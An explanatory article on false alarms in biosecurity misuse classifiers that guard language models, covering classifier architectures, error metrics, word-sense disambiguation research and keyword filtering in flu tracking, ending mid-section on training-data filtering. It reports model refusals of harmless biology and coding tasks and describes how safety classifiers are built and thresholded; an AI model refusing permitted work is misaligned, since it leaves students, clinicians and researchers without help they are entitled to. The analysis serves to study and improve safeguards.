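# Why biosecurity classifiers flag ordinary words that have more than one meaning

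## What these classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A misuse classifier is an automated system that labels a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, as allowed or as possible help with serious harm. Companies that offer large language models (programs such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini that reply to text with text) run these classifiers alongside them. Much of this work concerns biosecurity, which here means keeping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

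The same classifiers also stop harmless requests. Some of these false alarms may come from polysemous words, which have several senses. "Strain", "culture" and "agent" each have a biological sense and an ordinary one, and a classifier may react to the biological sense when the user meant the ordinary one. In most of the false alarms that users and researchers have documented, however, the word did have its biological sense, but the task was harmless. These two errors need different remedies. Developers need to know which designs reduce false alarms without letting more hazardous requests through.

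### Where a classifier sits

Fable 5 is a version of Claude that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks the main model for a restricted biology task, or when the model produces a harmful output. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it.

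An exchange classifier checks the request and the answer together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built one at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It first assesses the request alone, then rechecks the answer alongside the request as each batch of words is added. They wanted to make deliberate evasion harder, since an answer that looks innocent alone can mean something else when read with the request. In principle, the extra context should also help the classifier interpret ambiguous words.

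Another option is to leave the text aside and work from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes each word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns those numbers into a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the basic form. For a request of n tokens (words or pieces of words) with activations x₁ to xₙ, and a list of weights w learned from labelled examples,

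score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues studied cyberattacks, but they expect many of their findings to apply to other kinds of misuse.

Developers often chain classifiers into a cascade, in which a first check that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a slower, more thorough second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first check can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because its flags lead to a second check. The error rate users experience is therefore that of the whole cascade.

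### Blocks and refusals

Developers also train language models to decline harmful requests themselves. To a user, a refusal by the model may look much like a block by the classifier, but the two have separate causes, and retraining one system does not fix the other.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a set of biology research tasks for testing AI agents, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) call a block by the classifier an "API refusal" (the API is the channel through which software reaches a provider's model) and a refusal by the model itself a "model refusal". An API refusal pre-empts the model's reasoning, so it gives no evidence about how the model would have judged the task. The team identified API refusals from the raw record of each run, where a provider's block leaves a recognisable trace, such as a stock sentence or a field that gives "refusal" as the reason the output stopped. A second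 language model then went through the remaining records and marked the cases where the tested model had declined. In most of the set-ups they tested, API refusals outnumbered model refusals.

Other counts combine refusals by the model with blocks by a classifier. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models respond to protein-design requests. It counted a notice from Amazon's hosting service that content had been filtered as a direct refusal, while noting that the filtering happened outside the model's own decision-making. This is sensible for a laboratory choosing a service, since either event stops the work. But a rate of this kind measures over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests by the model or by a classifier around it, so we can learn little from it about the classifier alone.

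According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, flagged requests never reached Fable 5, and either a weaker Claude model answered instead or the system refused. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry but did not mark the answer itself. Evaluators who didn't check the logs could credit Fable 5 with the weaker model's answer and miss the false alarm.

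### Three causes of trouble

Suppose a runner asks how long to rest a muscle strain. A classifier that flags the question because "strain" can mean a variety of bacterium or virus has made a wrong-sense error: it reacted to a sense the word does not have in that sentence. (Linguists would call this "strain" a homonym, since its two senses descend from unrelated words, and would keep "polysemous" for words whose senses are related. The difference has no bearing on false alarms, and "polysemous" covers both from here on.)

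If a pupil asks what the parts of a cell do and the classifier flags the question, it has made a topic error. "Cell" does mean a living cell here, and the mistake is to treat a biological subject as a sign of danger. Most published complaints are of this type. A researcher's blog post, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), reports that Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and about what a *k*-mer is. A *k*-mer is a run of *k* consecutive letters in a genetic sequence, and the term has no everyday meaning to confuse with the technical one.

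A dual-use request is harder to judge. A scientist may ask how to grow a pathogen because, as Anthropic points out, making a live vaccine requires growing the organism it protects against. Anthropic's other example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. Such a request can leave the reader unsure even when every word is clear, because the same answer would help both a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme.

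Distinguishing word senses better can fix only wrong-sense errors. To reduce topic errors, developers need to define more precisely which biological tasks are dangerous. For dual-use requests, they need to decide how much risk to accept, and they may also need to know who is asking. Anthropic offers separate access for vetted researchers, according to its help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*.

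The border between a topic error and a dual-use request is a matter of judgement, so two careful people could report different error rates from the same log. One of the legitimate tasks that Wintermute and colleagues wrote asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. They expected that the word "toxin" might set off a filter. But they also warn that their legitimate tasks are not "perfectly safe", and they treat a refusal as a measure of strictness, which each developer may set differently. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside what the company has decided to restrict. For Fable 5, the restricted content includes dual-use virology and toxicology. Anthropic therefore counts a blocked vaccine researcher as the classifier working as intended, while the researcher will probably call it a false alarm.

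It is also hard for outsiders to tell why a particular request was blocked. Anthropic's help page tells blocked users that the filters found content matching patterns associated with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that the filters can flag legitimate queries by mistake. It does not identify the word or passage responsible, so the presence of "culture" in a blocked request is weak evidence that the classifier confused the word's meanings.

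### The measures

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system flags the request. If the developer lowers the threshold, the classifier flags more of everything, hazardous and harmless alike. Raising it has the opposite effect. Four measures describe the result:

- False-positive rate: the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags.
- Recall: the share of hazardous requests that it flags.
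- Precision: the share of flagged requests that are hazardous.
- Youden's J: recall minus the false-positive rate.

J equals 1 for a classifier that makes no mistakes. It equals 0 for one that flags hazardous and harmless requests at the same rate, so a system that blocks everything and one that blocks nothing both score 0. A negative J means the classifier flags harmless requests at a higher rate than hazardous ones.

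In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues apply J to refusals, using the refusal rate on benign requests as the false-positive rate and the refusal rate on dual-use requests as recall. The dual-use requests have a legitimate research setting, so a high J shows that a model treats the two groups differently but does not establish that it stops people who intend harm.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A service receives a million requests, of which 10 are hazardous, and its classifier has a recall of 90%. The table compares two false-positive rates.

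| | False-positive rate of 0.5% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests flagged | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 0.2% | about 1.8% |
| Youden's J | 0.895 | 0.8995 |

Precision is low in both columns because hazardous requests are so rare. Even at the lower rate, more than 98% of flags fall on harmless requests. The lower rate still greatly reduces the work of checking flags by hand, from about 557 flags for each hazardous request to about 57. J barely changes because it doesn't account for how rare hazardous requests are, so judging by J alone would make the two systems seem about equally good.

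Because nearly all traffic is harmless, a developer can closely estimate a classifier's false-positive rate from the share of all requests it flags, without labelling each request by hand. In the example, the classifier flags 0.501% of all requests, and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. This probably explains why Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate on "production traffic", while Anthropic describes the same figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries.

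A false-positive rate measured over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among biology requests. Suppose that one harmless request in a thousand concerns biology, and that a classifier blocks half of those and no other harmless requests. Its overall false-positive rate is only about 0.05%, but a biologist would find the service close to useless. Anyone reporting a false-positive rate should therefore specify which harmless requests were counted.

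A test set also needs enough harmless items. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests screening tools on biological sequences, gives the statistics for a set of 100. If a tool flags none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.95% at the usual 95% confidence level, so 100 items are too few to show that the rate is 1% or lower. By the same formula, showing a rate of 0.05% or lower would take about 6,000 harmless items with no false alarms. Small test sets can reveal gross over-blocking, but they cannot confirm the rates that developers aim for in everyday use.

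### Why a developer may accept more false alarms

Recall is 90% in both columns of the table above, so the lower false-positive rate is better. Lowering that rate without losing recall usually takes a better classifier. A developer who has only the existing classifier can move its threshold, but then reducing either false positives or false negatives increases the other.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raising the threshold cuts the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% and recall from 90% to 80%. Per million requests, the lower threshold then stops one more hazardous request but causes 4,500 more false alarms. Those false alarms may seem acceptable if the hazardous request could contribute to an epidemic, but they are plainly excessive if the answer would have added little to what a textbook offers. The choice depends on an estimate of harm that nobody can make with much confidence,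 and developers who fear a catastrophe will lean towards the lower threshold.

Developers set their classifiers' thresholds in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then measured how well they withstood attack. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the greatest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which deals with cybersecurity, describes a "safety margin" in which the company deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably benign. This lets fewer hazardous requests through, and someone who finds a small gap in the filter is likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to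 biology when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

That margin affects ordinary users. On June 10, the day after the launch, a newspaper ran an article titled *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). When Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August, it expected the change to improve uses such as learning about biology, understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and supporting health professionals on clinical tasks. Until then, students, patients and clinicians had been getting a weaker model for such questions.

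A single false alarm can lose a researcher far more than one answer. Weidener and colleagues note that in an automated protein-design pipeline, where each step feeds the next, a refusal at any step ends the whole run. If a job sends 100 harmless requests and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the job has about a 39% chance of at least one. At 0.05%, the chance is about 5%. Real requests within one job share a subject, so false alarms probably cluster, and some projects will fail repeatedly while others are never blocked.

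A refusal can also waste the user's preparation. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes writing a detailed plan for Fable 5 to translate a genomics program, which analyses RNA data, from one programming language to another. The system rejected the request at once on safety grounds and offered a weaker model.

Some researchers respond by switching to other models. The researcher behind bede.im and a colleague asked several models how saponin, a plant compound, breaks open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did the open-weight models they tested, which anyone can download and run without a provider's classifier.

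## How software works out which sense of a word is meant

Word sense disambiguation means deciding which of a word's senses a sentence uses. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, traces the task to 1949, when Warren Weaver observed in a memorandum on machine translation that replacing words one by one would fail for literary texts. Researchers have since measured many systems on shared test sets, and the results indicate how often good software can still be expected to confuse a strain in a runner's calf with a strain of bacteria.

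### Dictionaries and the Lesk method

A disambiguation system needs a list of senses to choose from, which researchers call a sense inventory. For English they mostly use WordNet, an electronic dictionary that gives each sense a short definition, often with synonyms and example sentences. WordNet divides words finely, listing 17 senses for the noun "field", among them enclosed farmland, a battlefield and land with something valuable beneath it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) compared WordNet with five professional dictionaries on 100 words with more than one meaning, and found an average of 4.44 senses per word in WordNet and 3.24 in the dictionaries. A misuse classifier needs a much coarser distinction, such as whether "culture" means something grown in a laboratory or something else.

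In 1986 Michael Lesk proposed a way to choose with nothing but a dictionary: take the sense whose definition shares the most words with the definitions of the neighbouring words. A simpler version, described here, compares each definition with the neighbouring words themselves. Take a dictionary with only two senses of "strain", worded for this example:

- Microbe: a group of bacteria or viruses that share inherited traits.
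- Injury: damage to a muscle from stretching it too far.

A user asks, "How long should a runner rest a calf muscle after a strain?" The program first drops "strain" itself and common words such as "how" and "a", which leaves "long", "runner", "rest", "calf" and "muscle". It then counts how many of these words appear in each definition. The microbe definition contains none of them and the injury definition contains "muscle", so the program chooses the injury sense. The table adds two requests that the program handles less well.

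| Request | Words shared with "microbe" | Words shared with "injury" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should a runner rest a calf muscle after a strain? | 0 | 1 ("muscle") | Injury, correct |
| How long does a strain take to heal? | 0 | 0 | No decision |
| Which strain do sprinters and hurdlers share most often? | 1 ("share") | 0 | Microbe, wrong |

Any human reader can work out the sense meant in the second request from "heal", but that word doesn't appear in the definition. In the third, the program chooses the wrong sense because the microbe definition happens to contain "share". Rewriting the definition without that word would fix the error but might well cause one in another sentence. When the counts tie, a program usually chooses the word's most common sense. That is a reasonable guess in general text. On the test set that Philippov and colleagues used, always choosing the sense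 WordNet lists first is right 61.6% of the time.

From the 1990s, researchers trained systems on sentences in which people had labelled the senses of words. One useful pattern, described by David Yarowsky in 1995, is that a word tends to keep one sense within a given phrase, so "strain" almost always means an injury in "muscle strain" and almost never does in "bacterial strain". According to Navigli, these trained systems levelled off at about 70 to 73% on the standard tests. Further progress came from representing words differently.

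### One vector for every use of a word

An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector. Older methods, such as word2vec and GloVe, compute each word's vector from the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text. Words with similar neighbours get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

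These methods give a word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what that vector contains when the word has several senses. For a word with two senses, their result is

v(word) ≈ α₁ · v(sense 1) + α₂ · v(sense 2)

α₁ = f₁ / (f₁ + f₂), α₂ = f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of times each sense occurs in the training text. The sense vectors are the ones training would have produced if someone had first gone through the text and marked every occurrence with its sense.

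In the team's mathematical model of text, a word's vector equals the average of the vectors around it, after a linear transformation that is the same for every word. If 60% of the occurrences of "strain" concern microbes, then 60% of the surroundings in that average come from writing about microbes, so the average splits into a microbe part with weight 0.6 and a remainder with weight 0.4.

Arora and colleagues found that the vector of a word with several senses is close to, but not exactly, a weighted sum of its sense vectors. Marking senses by hand throughout a whole body of text would take too long, so they tested this on artificial polysemous words. They replaced both members of each pair of unrelated words with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia, trained new vectors, and compared each made-up word's vector with the weighted sum of the two original vectors. With 10 pairs, the average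 cosine was about 0.9 for both embedding methods they tried. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.75 for one method and 0.77 for the other. For real words, they built sense vectors from WordNet's definitions and examples, and the average cosine between a word's own vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76.

A toy example with invented numbers shows what this does to a classifier. Let vectors have only two numbers, with the biology sense of "strain" at (1, 0) and the ordinary sense at (0, 1), and let the weights be 0.6 and 0.4:

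v(strain) = 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4)

cosine with the biology direction = 0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.83

"Strain" scores 0.83 in every sentence, including one about a runner's calf, so a filter that flags any word scoring above 0.5 would flag it every time. Training the vectors on text with less biology in it would lower the score for every use of the word. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the cosine score is about 0.39, so the filter would pass the runner's question and also every question about a bacterial strain. A filter that relies only on a fixed vector can reduce false alarms only by missing more of the uses it should flag.

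Neighbouring words reduce the problem if the filter scores a whole request. Averaging the vector for "strain" with those of two ordinary words, each at (0, 1), gives (0.2, 0.8), whose cosine with the biology direction is about 0.24. A long request about sport would therefore pass even with fixed vectors. Averaging helps less when a request has only two or three words, and it may not help enough when a long request contains several ambiguous words.

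The separate senses can still be recovered from the fixed vector. Arora and colleagues decomposed word vectors into combinations of about 2,000 shared components. For "spring", they found one component close to "dampers" and "brakes", another close to "flowers" and another close to "creek". But the decomposition, like the vector, is the same in every sentence, so software needs the surrounding words to choose among the components.

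### A new vector in every sentence

Language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. BERT starts with a fixed vector for each word and passes all the sentence's vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a weighted mixture of the other words' vectors to each word's vector. BERT computes the weights from the vectors, so "muscle" can change the vector for "strain" much more than "the" does. Its developers trained it to fill in words they had blanked out of ordinary text. Predicting a missing word well depends on the context, so the vectors came to reflect it.

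In the toy example, "strain" in "muscle strain" might come out of the last layer as (0.1, 0.9). Its cosine with the biology direction is then

0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.11

and the filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets it pass. The same word in a sentence about bacteria would get a vector near (1, 0), and the filter would still flag it.

Measurements on real models support this. Navigli cites a 2019 analysis by Kawin Ethayarajh, which found that, on average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's BERT vectors across contexts. Other researchers found that BERT's vectors for a word with several senses often form a separate cluster for each sense. Daniel Loureiro and Alípio Jorge used these clusters to identify senses, assigning each new use of a word to the nearest sense vector. In 2019, this simple method beat every earlier trained system. The vectors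 are less reliable at separating very similar senses, and they tend to over-represent common ones.

Most chatbots run on models that compute each word's vector from only that word and the words before it. In "a strain in my calf", the vector for "strain" cannot reflect "calf", but the vectors for later words can reflect both. A linear probe that averages over the whole request can use the information in those later vectors.

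A classifier built on contextual vectors may still ignore the context. It learns from labelled examples and can rely on any feature that separates them. Ethayarajh also found that a word's vectors in different sentences resemble one another more than they resemble those of unrelated words, so the vectors still indicate which word it is. We can add this to the toy example as a third number that is 1 for "strain" and 0 for every other word. Suppose the training set has a hazardous request about a bacterial strain, which contains the vector (0.9, 0.1, 1), and harmless requests about cooking and travel, which contain vectors such as (0, 1, 0). A classifier could sort this set perfectly using only the first number or only the third. But only the classifier that uses the third would flag "muscle strain", which is now (0.1, 0.9, 1).

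Adding harmless uses of "strain" to the training set would fix the problem in this example, because the third number would no longer separate the two groups. Tests that put alarming words into harmless requests can reveal the problem. A classifier's design, such as being built on BERT or on a large language model, is therefore weak evidence that it avoids wrong-sense errors.

### How accurate current systems are

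*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context test, which measures how well a system uses context to distinguish a word's senses. The system receives two sentences that contain the same word and answers whether the word has the same sense in both. A system that relies on a fixed vector for each word can only guess, because the vector is identical in both sentences. Navigli gives scores of just under 70% for BERT after training on the task, 77.5% for a specialised system from 2023, and about 80% for people.

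The test also measures something besides the understanding of words. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models (three large and three small) two tasks built from the same 20 words, including "seal", "mole" and "crane". In one task, the model had to choose the word's sense in a single sentence from a short list of broad senses. In the other, it compared the word's use in two sentences, with the same list in view. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they averaged 92.7% on choosing and 84.9% on comparing. Without the list, their average on comparing fell to 78.5%.

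Most of the comparison errors came from treating one sense as two. Even with the list and written reasoning, the models correctly classified 95.4% of the pairs with different senses but only 73.8% of the pairs with the same sense. For instance, they separated a "club" that people join for sport from a "club" in the sense of an administrative body, which people had labelled as the same sense. When Zhou and colleagues had annotators review 120 of the apparent errors, the annotators judged the model's answer correct in 39. Excessive splitting should do little harm in a misuse classifier, which only has to separate the biological senses from the rest. The 92.7% figure is more relevant, although "strain", "culture" and "agent" were not among the 20 words.

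Model size also mattered. One of the small models, Mistral with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), chose the right sense 89.2% of the time when it reasoned in writing and 68.8% when it answered directly. A classifier that has to check every request with little computation may not have time for written reasoning, so a developer cannot assume that it picks the right sense as often as the large model it protects.

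Other studies use running text and WordNet's full list of senses. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence and the WordNet definitions of one word in it, and asked them to choose the right definition. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, scored 82.3% with no examples and 83.2% with three, level with ConSeC, the best specialised system they tested. Philippov and colleagues report that, in the same study, a human expert scored 91.25% on a random sample of 400 items, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4o.

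Philippov and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 57 models. They suspected that many of the remaining errors were actually mistakes in the answer key, so they picked out 363 items where answers from versions of GPT-5.5 differed from the key and had three professional lexicographers judge each one independently. The review changed 211 answers and removed 56 items that had no defensible answer, leaving 4,861 items. The table gives some of their results.

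| System | Correct | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|
| Always the sense WordNet lists first | 61.6% | |
| ConSeC (specialised system, 2021) | 84.9% | |
| Glite LENS (small specialised system, 2026) | 90.5% | $0.13 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight language model) | 93.4% | $368 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | $10,700 |

GPT-5.5 helped select the items for review, which might have tilted the corrected key in its favour. The effect is probably small, because Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not used in the selection and scored 95.2% and 94.9%. The figure for Glite LENS deserves more caution, because the team built that system and trained it on labels from GPT-5.5. Glite LENS scored 87.4% against the older answer key, which predates both the system and its training labels. Even so, Glite LENS is cheap enough to check every word of a large service's traffic, whereas GPT-5.5 at its price could serve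 only as a second check on a few requests.

Most of the best models' remaining errors involve distinctions that a misuse classifier could ignore. When Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's senses into broader concepts, the same answers from GPT-5.5 scored 98.7%. The lexicographers also had trouble with the fine senses. All three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the disputed items, which rose to 63.1% after merging. The systems' scores are upper limits in one respect, because the systems were given the list of possible senses, while a misuse classifier normally receives only the request.

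### Biomedical words

Two public test sets use vocabulary closer to that of biosecurity. The older, NLM-WSD, covers 50 ambiguous terms common in MEDLINE, a database of medical journal abstracts. According to *A Learning-Based Approach for Biomedical Word Sense Disambiguation*, the set has 100 examples of each term, and 11 annotators chose the senses. The annotators could also answer "none", and did for all 100 examples of "association".

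"Culture" is one of the 50 terms. *Disambiguation of biomedical text using diverse sources of information* quotes an example of each sense. One abstract concerns a "quality management culture" in Polish healthcare, and another a culture of blood cells exposed to a toxin from streptococcus bacteria. A system that separates the two senses correctly would let a misuse classifier clear the Polish abstract. It would also identify the laboratory sense in the blood-cell abstract, but the classifier would still have to decide whether a study of how human cells respond to a bacterial toxin is dangerous.

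Hand-labelling is slow, so Jimeno-Yepes, McInnes and Aronson (2011), in *Exploiting MeSH indexing in MEDLINE to generate a data set*, built a second set, MSH WSD, automatically. Human indexers had already tagged MEDLINE articles with subject headings from a controlled list called MeSH. The team looked for ambiguous terms whose senses corresponded to different headings. For each term, they collected articles that contained it and had only one of those headings, then used that heading to label the term's sense.

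This is efficient, but the label describes the article's subject and isn't derived from the sentence. A system could score well by recognising what an article is about, without working out how it uses a particular word. That is the wrong skill to reward in a misuse classifier, because reacting to the subject causes topic errors. Both sets also consist of formal scientific abstracts, so a high score on either would not show that a system can handle the short, informal requests people send to a chatbot, such as a question about a pulled muscle.

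### Where errors remain

Rare senses remain the best-documented weakness. Meconi and colleagues tested models on hard items that earlier specialised systems had all got wrong, and GPT-4o got 45.6% of them right. Navigli describes an experiment in which Yae and colleagues replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one but kept the sentence and the list of senses. GPT-4 was right about 56% of the time, compared with about 70% on ordinary multiple-choice items. The model had evidently been relying on what it had learned about the word as well as on the context, and such learning favours the usual sense.

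Some of this bias comes from the training labels. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, the hand-labelled collection that most specialised systems train on, and then retrained three older systems without changing their design. Accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on items where the right answer was not the first sense in WordNet, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest. Which sense is rare depends on the training text. The microbial sense of "strain" may be rare in general prose, but in a classifier's training data the word may appear mainly in requests about pathogens. The muscle injury would then be the rare sense, and a bias towards the common one would produce false alarms.

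Short texts give software less context for choosing a sense. One test sentence in the Philippov set says that a "study" focuses on a microbe, and "study" there could mean the investigation or the published report. The next sentence mentions "the report", which shows that the second sense is meant. Adding five preceding sentences and one following sentence raised the accuracy of two Gemma models by 0.91 and 0.78 points. When Meconi and colleagues added a sentence on either side, DeepSeek-V3 improved and GPT-4o did not. These effects are small, but the test items were already full sentences, mostly from edited prose, and missing context may reduce accuracy much more for a three-word query.

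Software is less accurate on specialist text than on general text. GPT-4o, for example, scored 76.8% on a set drawn from 42 subject areas. The list of senses it chooses from may also lack the right one. WordNet has no entry for "input" as a box to type in on a screen, and its only sense of "mute" for a person is medical, which does not fit someone who chooses to stay silent. At least one lexicographer marked 77 of the 363 disputed items as unanswerable. When the right sense is missing, a system that must choose from the list will choose a wrong one, and this is likely to happen with new technical usage too.

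### What this offers a misuse classifier

None of the studies above tests a disambiguation system in a biosecurity misuse classifier, so they do not measure how many false alarms it would remove or how many hazardous requests it would let through. Navigli argues that language software may no longer need a separate disambiguation component, because large models resolve word senses when they process text. It is still unclear whether a classifier built on such a model learns from its training examples to use that ability.

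Disambiguation errors could also lower recall. In an invented example, a classifier has a recall of 90%, and its developer cancels a flag whenever a second system classifies the suspicious word as having its everyday sense. If the second system misclassifies one biological use in 50, it releases one in 50 of the hazardous requests that the classifier had caught, and recall falls to about 88%. The developer gets rid of most wrong-sense errors, but that is not worth the lost recall if nearly all the false alarms are topic errors.

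Philippov and colleagues found by accident that Anthropic's safety filter declined some of their test questions about word meanings. When they ran Claude Fable 5 on the test set on July 1, 2026, the filter declined 297 of the 4,861 items (6.1%) on both attempts. Each item asked only which sense a word had in a published passage. The team gave the declined items to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, which answered 93.9% of them correctly.

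One document accounted for 209 of the refusals and another for 80, leaving 8 for the rest of the test set. Items from the same document test different words but share a subject, and each item came with several surrounding sentences. A filter that confused word senses would probably have refused scattered items in many documents, so the clustering points to topic errors. The team does not name the two documents in its account of the refusals, but the collections they came from include an article about cancer research and one about a microbe. The evidence is not conclusive, since one misread word that recurs throughout an article could also have caused a cluster.

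## Keyword lists in disease monitoring and training-data filtering

The simplest screening software flags any text that contains a term from a list. This is fast and needs little computing power, and a reviewer can always see which term caused a flag. But the software flags a listed word whatever sense the writer meant and whatever kind of sentence it appears in. To reduce false flags, developers can drop the words that cause the most of them, require two terms to occur together, or pass the matches to a second system that reads the context. Researchers who tracked influenza on Twitter tried these remedies and measured the results, as did others who later filtered training data for language models.

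### A government list with everyday words

In April 2011 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil-liberties group, filed a freedom-of-information request about the Department of Homeland Security's media monitoring. After EPIC sued, the department released a manual that lists the terms its analysts search for. According to Reason's *Words That Catch the Eyes of DHS Spies*, the list includes "plot", "drill" and "exercise" as well as "sarin" and "anthrax". WTOP's *Key words raise red flags for Homeland Security* (2012) found "bridge", "cancelled" and "delays" under infrastructure security, and suggested that "pork" and "swine" were listed because of health concerns.

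A list like this can cause both wrong-sense errors and topic errors. When a carpenter writes about buying a drill, the match is a wrong-sense error if the department meant emergency drills. A commuter who complains of delays uses "delays" in the sense the department intended, so a false alarm there is a topic error.

Whether the commuter's message is a false alarm depends on what the analysts wanted. The manual gives the purpose as "situational awareness", and a train delay may well be relevant to that. EPIC accused the department of looking for dissent, which an official denied. Schneier (2012), in *The Keywords the DHS Is Using to Analyze Your Social Media Posts*, found it hard to tell what the department was doing with the programme. Nobody can calculate the list's precision without a count of the matches and how many proved useful.

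### Fever on Twitter

The influenza researchers could check their results against official statistics. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish the share of patients with influenza-like illness each week. Culotta (2010), in *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages*, tried to predict that share from over 500 million messages, using the model

logit(P) = β₁ · logit(Q) + β₂ + ε

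where P is the share of patients with the illness, Q is the share of messages that contain a chosen keyword, logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), and ε is an error term. Culotta fitted the two β values on 20 weeks of data and tested the predictions on the next 16. With "flu" as the only keyword, the predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the official figures, where 1 would be a perfect match. Counting messages that contained "flu", "cough", "headache" or "sore throat" raised it to 0.95.

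"Fever" did badly because many people used it figuratively, as in "I've got Bieber fever", so Culotta left it off the list of four. This prevented the false matches the word would have caused but also lost true reports of fever, even though the CDC's definition of influenza-like illness requires one. The loss did little harm because the system only had to follow a trend, and enough sick people mentioned a cough or a sore throat. But a misuse classifier has to judge each request separately, so deleting an ambiguous word from its list would let through any hazardous request that only that word would have caught.

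Most of the remaining problems were topic errors. Of the 387,405 messages that contained "flu", 37,010 also contained "shot" and 166,123 contained a web link, often to a news story. "Flu" means the illness in all of these, but many of the writers were not ill, so a vaccine recall could look like an outbreak.

Culotta added a second stage, a classifier that counts the words in a message and ignores their order. Culotta trained it on 206 messages that already contained one of the four terms. Of these messages, 160 were true reports of illness. The classifier's precision was 92.8% and its recall was 88.1%. Accepting all 206 messages would have given a precision of 78% and a recall of 100%, so the second stage raised precision by about 15 points and lowered recall by about 12.

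In ordinary weeks, this barely changed the predictions. Culotta then simulated false outbreaks by adding up to 100,000 irrelevant messages to the data. The classifier cut the mean squared error from 0.077 to 0.023, although the largest additions overwhelmed every method.

Requiring two terms together is a cruder way to use context. Doan, Ohno-Machado and Collier (2012), in *Enhancing Twitter Data Analysis with Simple Semantic Filtering*, collected 386,199 messages with a term for a respiratory symptom or illness and found a correlation of 0.886 with the CDC's figures. When they also required the word "flu", 9,034 messages remained and the correlation rose to 0.971. Removing messages with web links raised it to 0.975. Adding filters for negation, jokes, smileys and unrelated hashtags raised it to 0.978, which was not a statistically significant gain. Keeping only messages from the United States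 helped more than those four filters combined, but that gain was not significant either.

Deeper analysis of the text was more useful in a flu season that was harder to track. Lamb, Paul and Dredze (2013), in *Separating Fact from Fear*, found that about half of the flu messages in their labelled data expressed concern about flu rather than reporting a case. A person who fears catching flu and a person who has it may both write "flu" and "worried". The team therefore gave their classifier information about grammar, such as which noun comes before the verb. For tracking, they used a simpler version that relied mostly on short word sequences.

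In the 2009–10 swine flu season, the correlation with official figures was 0.98 for keywords and 0.99 for the classifier. In the milder 2011–12 season, it fell to 0.66 for keywords and 0.80 for the classifier. The first season alone would have given Lamb and colleagues little reason to look beyond keywords.

Some topic errors remain even when a classifier checks the text that a keyword filter has selected. *OMG U got flu?* (2011) reports that the false positives left after both stages included questions, hypothetical statements and accounts of events long past.

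### A term list for biological threats

Developers can use the same two stages to remove hazardous material from a language model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, used this filtering for open-weight models, which users can retrain to undo refusals. The researchers reasoned that dangerous knowledge would be much harder to extract from a model that had never learned it.

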